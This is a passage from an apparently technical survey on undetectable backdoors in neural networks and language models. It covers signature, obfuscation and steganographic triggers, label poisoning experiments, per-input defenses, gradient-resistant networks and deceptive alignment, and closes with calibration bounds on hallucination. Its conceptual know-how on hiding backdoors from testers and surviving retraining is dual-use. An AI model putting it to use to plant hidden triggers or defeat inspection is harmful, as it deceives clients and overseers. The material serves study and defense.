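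This proof is also a reduction. A solver receives a batch of lists that are either all honest or all comb-shaped. It uses them as a classifier's features, finishes the training as usual and gives the classifier to a backdoor tester. These steps are the same in both cases and do not require the secret, so whenever the tester is right about the classifier, the solver can correctly identify the batch. An efficient tester would therefore solve the lattice problems.

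The reduction explains why inspection doesn't reveal the backdoor. The firm computes the trained weights honestly from the random lists and the data, so seeing the weights can't help an efficient tester detect the backdoor any more than seeing the lists does. The firm could even prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, since it tampered only with the random number generator.

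However, this backdoor is easy to replicate because the firm adds the same s to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key s. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a white-box undetectable backdoor for another kind of random neural network with one hidden layer. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

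*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks. It also points out a weakness in the random Fourier construction, which is that outsiders without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the firm's. The original paper on that construction doesn't examine whether outsiders can find examples as strong as the firm's.

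The formula for the features suggests why random changes to the input can also flip the label. A random change of length 1 shifts the angle inside each cosine by roughly a full turn, but by a different amount for each feature, so the sign of the new sum has little to do with the sign of the old one. The firm's key has length 2√k, where k is the number of input values it changes, and k has to be large for the key to stay secret. An outsider who tries a few random changes can therefore expect to flip the label with a change much shorter than the key. The key still lets the firm flip any label in a single step without querying the model, but outsiders can flip labels too.

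### What a certifier can conclude

A certifier is an algorithm that certifies that a model has no adversarial examples within some budget. Suppose a training procedure produces only robust classifiers, but has an undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the budget. Every input to a backdoored model then has an adversarial example. If an efficient certifier approves 99% of the honestly trained models, it must also approve about 99% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise its decisions could be used to detect the backdoor. An efficient certifier that almost never approves a fragile model must therefore reject nearly all the robust ones too.

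For a certifier that can only query the model, this applies to every training procedure, current or future, because the signature construction works for all of them. The budget only has to be large enough to fit a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning covers any conceivable robust learning algorithm, but against a certifier that reads the weights, it covers only those that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. Some training procedures can't have one, because they produce networks whose weights let anyone calculate a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the label. A tampered model with triggers inside that budget can't pass this check, since the proof would be false.

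Random Fourier features don't provide a convincing example. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the firm can plant its backdoor even if it trains the output weights with a method that certifies robustness. But the certificate covers only small changes to the features, and the key reverses every feature. If outsiders can flip labels with changes smaller than the key, the honest classifiers weren't robust to changes as large as the key.

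Kalavasis and colleagues fill this gap with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs without changing what they do. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient tester can tell their rewritten versions apart. In the paper's setting, an honest firm trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it to protect its trade secrets and training data. A dishonest firm adds a hidden branch to the network before obfuscating it.

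The lock on this branch is a pseudorandom generator, a public function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. The program contains a long string r, and the branch opens only if the input contains a seed that the generator turns into r. There are two cases to compare:

- If r is truly random and twice as long as a seed, almost certainly no seed produces it. The branch then never opens, so the program behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
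- If the firm instead computes r from a secret seed, the branch opens for anyone who knows that seed. No efficient tester can tell this r from a truly random one.

The working backdoor is therefore indistinguishable from the clean model. The branch also requires a valid signature, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

To lock the branch, the firm needs a way to generate logic puzzles together with their solutions, such that nearly all of the puzzles are hard for everyone else. Cryptographers call this average-case hardness, and pseudorandom generators provide it. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why worst-case hardness isn't enough. A type of puzzle is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but the instances the firm knows how to make might still be easy.

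With obfuscation, the argument also applies to certifiers that read the weights. Even if the original training method is perfectly robust, an efficient certifier can't tell its obfuscated models from tampered ones. But this requires obfuscating the honest models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as inefficient and far from practical. A client could also insist on receiving the network before it is obfuscated.

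### The premises behind "detecting backdoors is impossible"

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That conclusion depends on who trains the model, which problems are hard, what kind of model it is and what the tester can do.

The argument assumes a malicious trainer who controls either the finished model or the random numbers used to train it. The bank could take away some of that control by supplying the random numbers itself, or having several parties generate them jointly, and then requiring a cryptographic proof that the firm trained the model as agreed. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The proof also offers little protection if the bank relies on the firm's expertise to choose the training method, because the firm could choose one that suits its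 own purposes.

The hardness assumptions are unproven but widely trusted. In practice, the input also needs enough room for a trigger. If the trigger in the loan example used only the last four digits of the requested amount, the bank could find it by trying all 10,000 endings on one refused application. A 512-bit signature would fill about 154 decimal digits, far more than any loan amount has. The theorems therefore apply much better to images and long documents than to short forms.

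The results also cover different kinds of model:

| Construction | Honest training procedure | Undetectable by | Unproven assumption | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Random Fourier features | Reading the weights | Certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | No |
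| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by obfuscation | Reading the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Yes |

Only the signature construction applies to every training procedure without also changing the honest model, and it hides the backdoor only from testers who can query the model but not inspect its weights. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a white-box version for all procedures unlikely. Such a version would fail, for example, when training makes no random choices and the tester has the training data, because the tester could repeat the training and compare the weights. This test counts as efficient in the theory, although a bank that outsourced its training may not be able to afford it.

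The white-box results hold only if the tester's computing time is limited. With unlimited time, a tester could try every possible key for the random Fourier construction and find the one that produces half-integers.

The tester in these definitions also never sees a triggered input. A bank that uses the model will receive some, and they can reveal the firm's backdoor. If investigators obtain one customer's application before and after the triggering change, they can recover the key to the random Fourier backdoor and confirm it against the weights. With the signature backdoor, changing any single bit of the signature makes it invalid, and the model goes back to refusing the loan. If the model is supposed to be robust, a reversal after such a small change would be strong evidence of tampering.

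The theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would often not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of the poisoned data. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the true labels follow a simple enough pattern.

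## Which real backdoors the cryptographic results cover

An undetectable backdoor needs a trainer who can rewrite the finished model or rig the random numbers used to train it. Many attackers have less power. Someone who slips bad examples into a public dataset, for instance, doesn't edit the weights directly. Besides inspecting a model, clients can also check each input as it arrives, train the model further, or combine several of its answers so that no single answer matters much.

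### Obfuscated networks and language models

The result based on obfuscation covers more models than the other white-box results because the firm can train the network by any method. It does assume that honest firms obfuscate their models too. The theory of obfuscation deals with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, so Kalavasis and colleagues turn the neural network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a neural network.

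In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that obfuscation alone would be enough to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solved this problem by hiding the difference in a branch locked with a pseudorandom generator.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the attack to language models. An attacker can hide a trigger in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values, but text has no such bits, and a reader can see every change. For text, they use steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. For example, a writer could use "big" to mean 0 and "large" to mean 1, and make a similar choice wherever two words would do. The text would read normally, but a model with the code built in could recover the bits and check them for a signature. At one bit per choice, a 512-bit signature would take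 512 choices, so the trigger suits long documents better than short questions. The proof assumes that the attacker has a suitable steganographic function.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the size of the circuit shows why. A language model with 7 billion weights performs about 7 billion multiplications for each token, and each multiplication takes several hundred logic gates, so the circuit would have trillions of gates before obfuscation. In theory, obfuscation counts as efficient even if it squares the size of the program, which here would mean more than 10²⁴ gates. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic obfuscation that requires less computation could support a practical version.

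Language models usually reach their users in other forms. Open-weight models come as ordinary weights that anyone can read and train further, while closed models run on the developer's servers and clients can only send queries. A dishonest developer of a closed model doesn't need obfuscation, because the signature backdoor already works against clients who can't see the weights. The obfuscation result would matter most when a firm hands over a model but wants to keep its workings secret.

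### Planting a trigger rule through labels

Attackers also differ in how they get information about the trigger into the model. The signature backdoor changes the finished model, and the random Fourier backdoor changes the random numbers used in training. Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. In most published attacks on language models, however, the attacker controls only some of the training data and its labels. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get the cryptographic protection the others have.

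Let V be the trigger rule, which assigns 1 to every input that should set off the backdoor and 0 to every other input. The attacker prepares m training examples, giving a malicious response to each input where V = 1 and a normal response to the rest. The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs and run the training, but V may influence the model only through which response each example gets. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work.

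Kaneko's main lemma is that any procedure that installs V in this way also learns V. To predict whether a new input is a trigger, one can train a model on the m examples, run it on the input and see whether it gives the malicious response. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability

ε₁ · p + ε₀ · (1 − p),

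where p is the share of inputs that are triggers. With ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 1% and p = 50%, the error is 3%.

This leaves the attacker with two kinds of rule:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, poisoning may be able to install it. But a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the same training and recover the rule about as accurately.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it.

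A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, such as its standing instructions, a defender with full access can read it. Otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels, so the lemma applies.

The lemma is useful mainly because it limits attackers. It is less useful to defenders, for whom recovering the rule means being able to predict whether a given input is a trigger. Anyone who can recognise the malicious response can already do this by running the backdoored model on the input.

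Recognising triggers is also easier than making them. In some common signature schemes, anyone can work out the public verification key from a few signed messages, and so learn to check signatures without being able to forge them. Ordinary training is very unlikely to discover such a check, but the lemma doesn't rule it out. A defender who recovered the check could block triggered inputs but not produce new ones.

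### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each test, an attacker trained a model to give a fixed malicious response to triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker then trained a fresh copy of the same base model to output "yes" if an input was a trigger and "no" otherwise.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all possible lists are triggers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. With 10,000 poisoned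 triggers, the accuracy on new inputs was:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

For the easy rule, attackers and defenders improved together as the number of examples grew. With 10 triggers, both were near 50%. With 1,000, attackers reached 68% to 83% and defenders 67% to 79%. For the hard rule, neither did better than guessing at any sample size. The attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised them without learning the rule.

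Sixteen numbers are far too few to make the hard rule cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on gradient descent learning such rules poorly, so the experiment shows a limit of ordinary fine-tuning. A specialised algorithm might still recover the hard rule from the same examples.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern in word choice. Averaged over the four models, attackers and defenders had accuracies of 86% and 84% for the sentence-structure attack, 79% and 80% for the writing-style attack, and 90% and 88% for the word-choice attack. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but they gave the attacker almost no advantage over a defender with comparable examples.

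The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its theorem covers only attacks that work through labels. It does not cover an attacker who also designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which may be hard to get. If a poisoner plants a long random password, a defender can easily learn the rule from a few triggered inputs, but one who has never seen a triggered input has nothing to learn from. The theorem doesn't help anyone decide whether a model has a backdoor.

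### Searching for ordinary triggers

A defender without any triggers can try trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make the model give a suspicious response. Kaneko tried this with Piccolo, a 2022 inversion method. The trigger rule required all of k secret strings to appear in the input, with k between 1 and 10. The defender used Piccolo to find strings that might belong to the trigger, built test inputs from them, labeled these with the backdoored model, and trained on the results.

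Kaneko compared how many examples the attacker and defender needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Each step is roughly a threefold increase, so the comparisons are coarse. When the defender had correct labels, the attacker's and defender's typical sample sizes were the same or one step apart for every k. With Piccolo's help instead, the defender did equally well for one or two strings and needed about one step more for three to eight. At nine strings, some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did.

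The test also favoured the defender. Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the malicious response, and the defender knew that response in advance. Every model it searched had a backdoor, so the results don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model. But they show that a defender can sometimes recover a simple planted trigger without having seen it used.

### Checking each input as it arrives

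Instead of judging a whole model in advance, a client can judge each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
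3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can run it on as many random inputs as needed. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins this game.

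The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Suppose each function in the class labels a single input 1 and all others 0. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose the f that labels x* 1 and an f* that labels some other random input 1. The backdoor would then remove an unusual label at x* instead of adding one. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that labels one input 1, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was in.

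Without limits on computing time, the defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best possible defender fails with a probability roughly proportional to d·ε, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. Suppose an attacker uses only d inputs that the class can label in every way, makes them all equally likely, and starts from a random labelling. Flipping the label of x* then gives another equally likely labelling, so the defender has no evidence of tampering.

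When d·ε is small, the defender can run the suspect function on a random sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, learn a new function from the results, and use it to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and compares the majority prediction with the suspect function's answer. For d = 100 and ε of one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an altered one. With enough repetitions, the defender's overall chance of losing the game is about 0.15%.

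The VC dimension of a neural network tends to be at least comparable to its number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, this defence would require the backdoor to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion. A signature backdoor is easily rare enough, but the learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so the guarantee has little practical use for a model of this size.

Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with an efficient learning algorithm is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the same voting scheme. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Defence can also be much faster than learning, as it is for decision trees.

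A decision tree asks yes/no questions about an input until it reaches a label. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has 1,000 possible endings. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular ending that takes 20 questions. There are at most 1,000 such endings, so a random input needs 20 or more questions at most 0.1% of the time.

Suppose a backdoor changes the labels of at most one input in a trillion. Any input that gets the same answers as the trigger in both the original and the backdoored tree also has its label changed. For such inputs to be rare enough, the trigger's two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. The path in the original tree almost always has fewer than 20, so the path in the backdoored tree must have more than 20. The defender can therefore win at least 99.9% of the time by rejecting any input that needs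 20 or more questions.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat every efficient defender in a richer class, Boolean circuits of polynomial size, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the original program uses a secret key to compute a random-looking yes/no answer for each input, and the attacker obfuscates that program.

To add a backdoor at x*, the attacker replaces the program's key with a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker also stores a wrong answer for x* in the program. If the stored answer were right, the program would behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell whether the stored answer is right or wrong, so an efficient defender can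 do barely better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

In this construction the attacker writes the function directly, which a poisoner can't do. Kaneko therefore argues that the same barrier doesn't arise for backdoors planted through labels. Much is still unknown about the classes between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask, for example, whether circuits with only a few layers relative to their size are efficiently defendable.

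"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" studies backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce its obfuscated construction but could produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers would at least have the training history of such a network. In the circuit construction, the comparable information is the original key, and anyone who had it could compute the right answer at x* and see that the program gives the wrong one.

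Neither deceptive alignment nor the loan example fully fits the game, because the trigger isn't drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. In the loan example, the dishonest firm decides what a triggered application looks like, so the positive results don't guarantee that a bank could detect one.

### Further training and added noise

A client can also try to damage a possible backdoor without looking for it, for example by training the model a little further on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that a dishonest trainer can prepare for this by converting any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the client trains it to do.

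Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the model's errors. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect its output, so every adjustment is zero and the weights stay the same. Taking a majority vote among three copies of a classifier would have a similar effect, since changing one weight can alter only one copy and the other two would outvote it.

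This protects the backdoor only from an inattentive client. Training an ordinary network on new data normally changes its weights, so weights that never changed would be suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well their white-box undetectable backdoors survive further training. With random Fourier features, retraining the output weights doesn't remove the backdoor, because the key still reverses every feature. Changing the random lists inside the cosines could eventually spoil the pattern the backdoor depends on.

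Another option is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model gives nearly the same output for any two inputs much closer together than the noise scale σ, even if the original model is malicious. The averaged outputs stay accurate only if the correct answers change smoothly as the input changes. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the outputs less accurate.

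Noise would scramble a signature in the lowest bits of an image. A trainer who expects this can use a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that the model can still decode the signature. Someone who wants a wrong answer for one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around it. Averaging the answers over that region would then return the wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

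### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Averaging over noise is vulnerable to this last attack because all its queries are close to the original input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues propose spreading the queries over the whole range of inputs, where an accurate model is nearly always right. The client then needs a random self-reduction, which is a way to work out the answer for one input from the answers for random others.

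Suppose every input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the correct label of (x₁, x₂) is the remainder of 3x₁ + 5x₂ after division by 101. The client knows that the rule has this linear form but doesn't know the multipliers 3 and 5. The model is right on 99% of inputs, but a backdoor makes it answer 0 for (10, 20), where the correct label is 29. The client can recover the correct label in four steps:

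1. Pick a random pair, such as (47, 88).
2. Subtract it from (10, 20), adding 101 to any negative number. This gives (64, 33).
3. Ask the model for the labels of (47, 88) and (64, 33). It answers 76 and 54.
4. Add the answers to get 130, and take the remainder after division by 101, which is 29.

Each of the two queries, taken alone, is a uniformly random pair, so the trainer can't aim the model's errors at it. The chance that the model errs on either query is at most 2%. If the client repeats the procedure 15 times with new random pairs and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a billion, though the client never finds out whether the model had a backdoor.

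Most models take real numbers from a limited range, so subtracting a random input can give a point outside that range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through the original input, with each point uniformly random on its own. They extend the line through the two points' labels back to the original input, repeat this several times and take the median. The client needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of values in an input. Learning a linear rule from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

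However, small errors grow by a factor of about n. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume is near its edge, so the two random points are usually close to each other and far from the original input. A small error in either label then tilts the line enough to cause a large error at the original input. To get an answer within δ of the ideal one, the client's model must be within δ/(20n) of the correct labels on nearly all inputs, and those labels must be equally close to a linear rule. For a credit score based on 100 values, an answer within 10 points would require both to be accurate to within 0.005 points.

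The trainer can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. An improved version removes this bias on average and reduces the growth in errors to about n^0.9. It requires some labelled examples, and any noise in the correct labels must be harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also extend the basic method to polynomial rules, but the errors grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 values, they grow by a factor of about 160,000, up to a constant.

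For inputs made of yes/no values, a client can sometimes obtain an entire clean model. Any rule on such inputs is a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends only on whether the number of "yes" values in some group is odd or even. If every parity in the true rule has a large enough weight, a known algorithm can find them all by querying an accurate model, even if that model has a backdoor. The client then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples, so the clean model is practically independent of the trainer's choices.

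This method covers short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few input values. The number of questions or relevant values can grow with the logarithm of n, the number of yes/no values in each input, and cleaning a model can then take much less work than learning one from scratch. But the guarantee requires a very accurate model. For 100 yes/no values and a decision tree that asks at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, questions, the model must be wrong on no more than one input in 360,000.

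All these methods require that the correct labels nearly follow a rule of a known kind. They also require a known input distribution, which the proofs assume is uniform. The client can check the model's accuracy on a sample of labelled examples but generally has to assume the form of the true rule. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if labels follow no pattern, the answers for other inputs contain no information about the one in question. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that querying the model is then essentially no better than collecting labelled examples.

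Modular arithmetic meets the conditions exactly, but most machine learning tasks don't obviously meet them. Photographs are far from uniform in the pixel cube, and nobody knows a low-degree polynomial that separates cats from dogs. Incomes and ages in loan applications aren't uniform either, and repayment depends partly on events that no application records. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether rules common in real data allow the same kind of defence.

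## Why a calibrated language model must sometimes fabricate

A client can clean a backdoored model without finding the backdoor only when the correct labels follow some pattern. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. A language model's training text mentions many such facts but never all of them. Kalai and Vempala, and later Kalai and colleagues, proved lower bounds on how often a calibrated model trained on such text must make facts up.

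### What calibration means here

Let p(y) be the probability that the source of the training text produces a statement y, and let g(y) be the probability that the model produces y when it generates text without a prompt. The model satisfies generative calibration if, in every group of statements with the same g(y), the average p(y) equals that g(y).

Suppose there are eight possible statements, A to H. The source produces A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% of the time each. It never produces E, F, G or H, which are false. A model gives A and B 30% each and the other six 6.7% each. The model is calibrated because these figures match the source's averages, which are 30% for A and B and 40%/6, or 6.7%, for the other six. But the model gives the four false statements a total of 27%, so it hallucinates 27% of the time.

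Calibration requires the model to give each group the right total probability, but not to distinguish true statements from false ones within a group. A model that gives each of the eight statements a probability of 12.5% is also calibrated, and it hallucinates half the time.

Miscalibration measures how far a model is from this condition. If we replace each p(y) with its group's average, miscalibration is the amount of probability, between 0 and 1, that would have to move to turn the result into g. A real model rarely gives two statements exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also allow groups that cover a range of probabilities.

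Calibrated stated confidence, unlike generative calibration, requires that a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose a model states a birthday with full confidence if it has memorised the date and otherwise says "I don't know". Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it never hallucinates. It lacks generative calibration because it gives no probability to birthdays that appear in the source but not in the training data. The theorems therefore don't prevent a model from reporting its confidence accurately without hallucinating.

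Calibration can also apply to single tokens. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Its next-word probabilities match the frequencies in ordinary text, so it is calibrated token by token. Yet it mostly produces gibberish, which contains few plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over pieces of information, where g(y) is the total probability of all the ways to word y. This calibration is hard to measure because a fact can have exponentially many wordings.

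### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if the training data give no clue to it without stating it. One example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A systematic fact follows from a rule, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written that down. There is no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts, and their 2024 theorem doesn't cover them.

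Many facts fall in between. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly guess what they ate on a day missing from the data. Facts also overlap, since a report that someone ate lunch at a restaurant implies that they have visited it.

The theorem assumes that each document states at most one fact, the source never produces a falsehood, and the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, so they strengthen a lower bound on its errors. Kalai and Vempala concede that some might make the task harder. For instance, hallucination might be less likely if a document could state several facts.

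### Estimating what the data lack

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from the source is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

A training example is a singleton if its fact appears in none of the other n − 1 examples. The singleton rate is therefore the share of examples that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, so it is a good estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next example will be new. On average, the singleton rate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n. With a million examples, the two differ by at most 0.6 percentage points with 99% probability, whatever the distribution of facts.

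The singleton rate is a share of examples, so it can differ a lot from the share of people who appear once. If half the people in a collection appear once and the other half appear nine times, 10% of the examples are singletons.

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in training data that cover much of the web, because developers remove many duplicates and because public meeting notes and similar documents contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. In many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

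### The bound for unprompted statements

The bound of Kalai and Vempala needs two more assumptions. False statements must greatly outnumber true ones, and the unseen statements must be alike. Given the training data, each unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. The proof then follows the probability of the unseen statements from the source to the model:

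1. The source gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the missing mass.
2. Averaging p within groups hardly lowers this total. Probability can leave an unseen statement only if a seen statement shares its group, and there are too few seen statements to take much away.
3. A perfectly calibrated model gives the unseen statements the same total as the averaged distribution does. Any other model can give them less, but only by as much as its miscalibration.
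4. A few unseen statements are true, but the model can't tell which. However it spreads its probability over them, nearly all of it lands on falsehoods.

Let R be the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. The second and fourth steps each lose at most R on average. To get a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala have to allow for a larger loss of 300R. Replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate costs a further 6.2/√n. The result is

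hallucination rate ≥ (singleton rate) − (miscalibration) − 300R − 6.2/√n.

Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of the posts about lunches describe a meal that no other post mentions. With a million posts and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms come to less than 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then have to hallucinate in at least 49.3% of its statements about lunches. The bound doesn't depend on the network's design or the training algorithm, because no algorithm can extract information that the data don't contain.

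Birthdays fit this version of the theorem badly. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the 300R term alone is 82 percentage points. The unseen statements also aren't equally likely to be true, because once the data include someone's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false. Kalai and Vempala give a relaxed version in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average, but it multiplies the 300R term by r. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues handles birthdays much better.

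### A calibrated model that does no worse

Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound is nearly tight, so calibration alone can't force a much higher hallucination rate. They construct a model that memorises every fact in the training data. It spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over the unseen statements, and the remaining probability evenly over the memorised facts. Only unseen statements can be false, so its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate. With a million training examples, its miscalibration is below 0.8 percentage points with 99% probability. It would be a bad language model in practice, since it generates famous facts no more often than obscure ones.

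The bound also depends on calibration, since a model can predict text well and still seldom hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Each ordinary document becomes a hundred times less likely, which raises the model's loss by at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, per document. This is usually small compared with the total loss on a long document. The model is badly miscalibrated and useless for generating text, but a hallucination bound based only on predictive loss would have to hold for it too.

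### When some unseen statements are more plausible

The assumption that unseen statements are alike rules out informed guesses about lunches. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it also leaves a model almost no chance of stating a new truth, because any discovery is an unseen statement and, under this assumption, each unseen statement is almost certainly false.

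They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. Each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, and all other unseen statements are as unlikely to be true as before. If every candidate has a probability of one half, a model that draws on the frontier will produce, on average, one new true statement for each hallucination. A calibrated model that gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, all of them on this frontier, would hallucinate about 10% of the time. The original bound would wrongly give a minimum of about 20%.

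In this extended theory, singletons also indicate how much a model could discover. For a nearly calibrated model, the expected probability of a discovery is at most about β times the singleton rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. The original bound therefore works best for facts like birthdays, where no unseen candidate stands out.

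### Changing the singleton rate in experiments

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) drew 10,000 film descriptions for each training set, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by changing how often the descriptions repeated. They then trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, and counted how many of the generated descriptions were false.

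The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when the data had no singletons to about 50% when they contained only singletons. A 50% rate doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality itself. They found that the exact relationship varied between models and kinds of data, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

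They also deliberately increased miscalibration while the singleton rate stayed fixed. In one set of bigram models, counting about 6% of the training examples twice cut hallucination by half in some cases. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts and so generating fewer uncertain statements. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

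Miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the bigram experiment with the kind of random noise that developers add to protect the privacy of people in the training data. The noise also made the models miscalibrated, but they hallucinated more as it increased. The bound allows this, because miscalibration lowers only the minimum hallucination rate. A model can be miscalibrated because it favours facts it has learned well, or because it has learned the source badly.

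### Generating a valid text and recognising one

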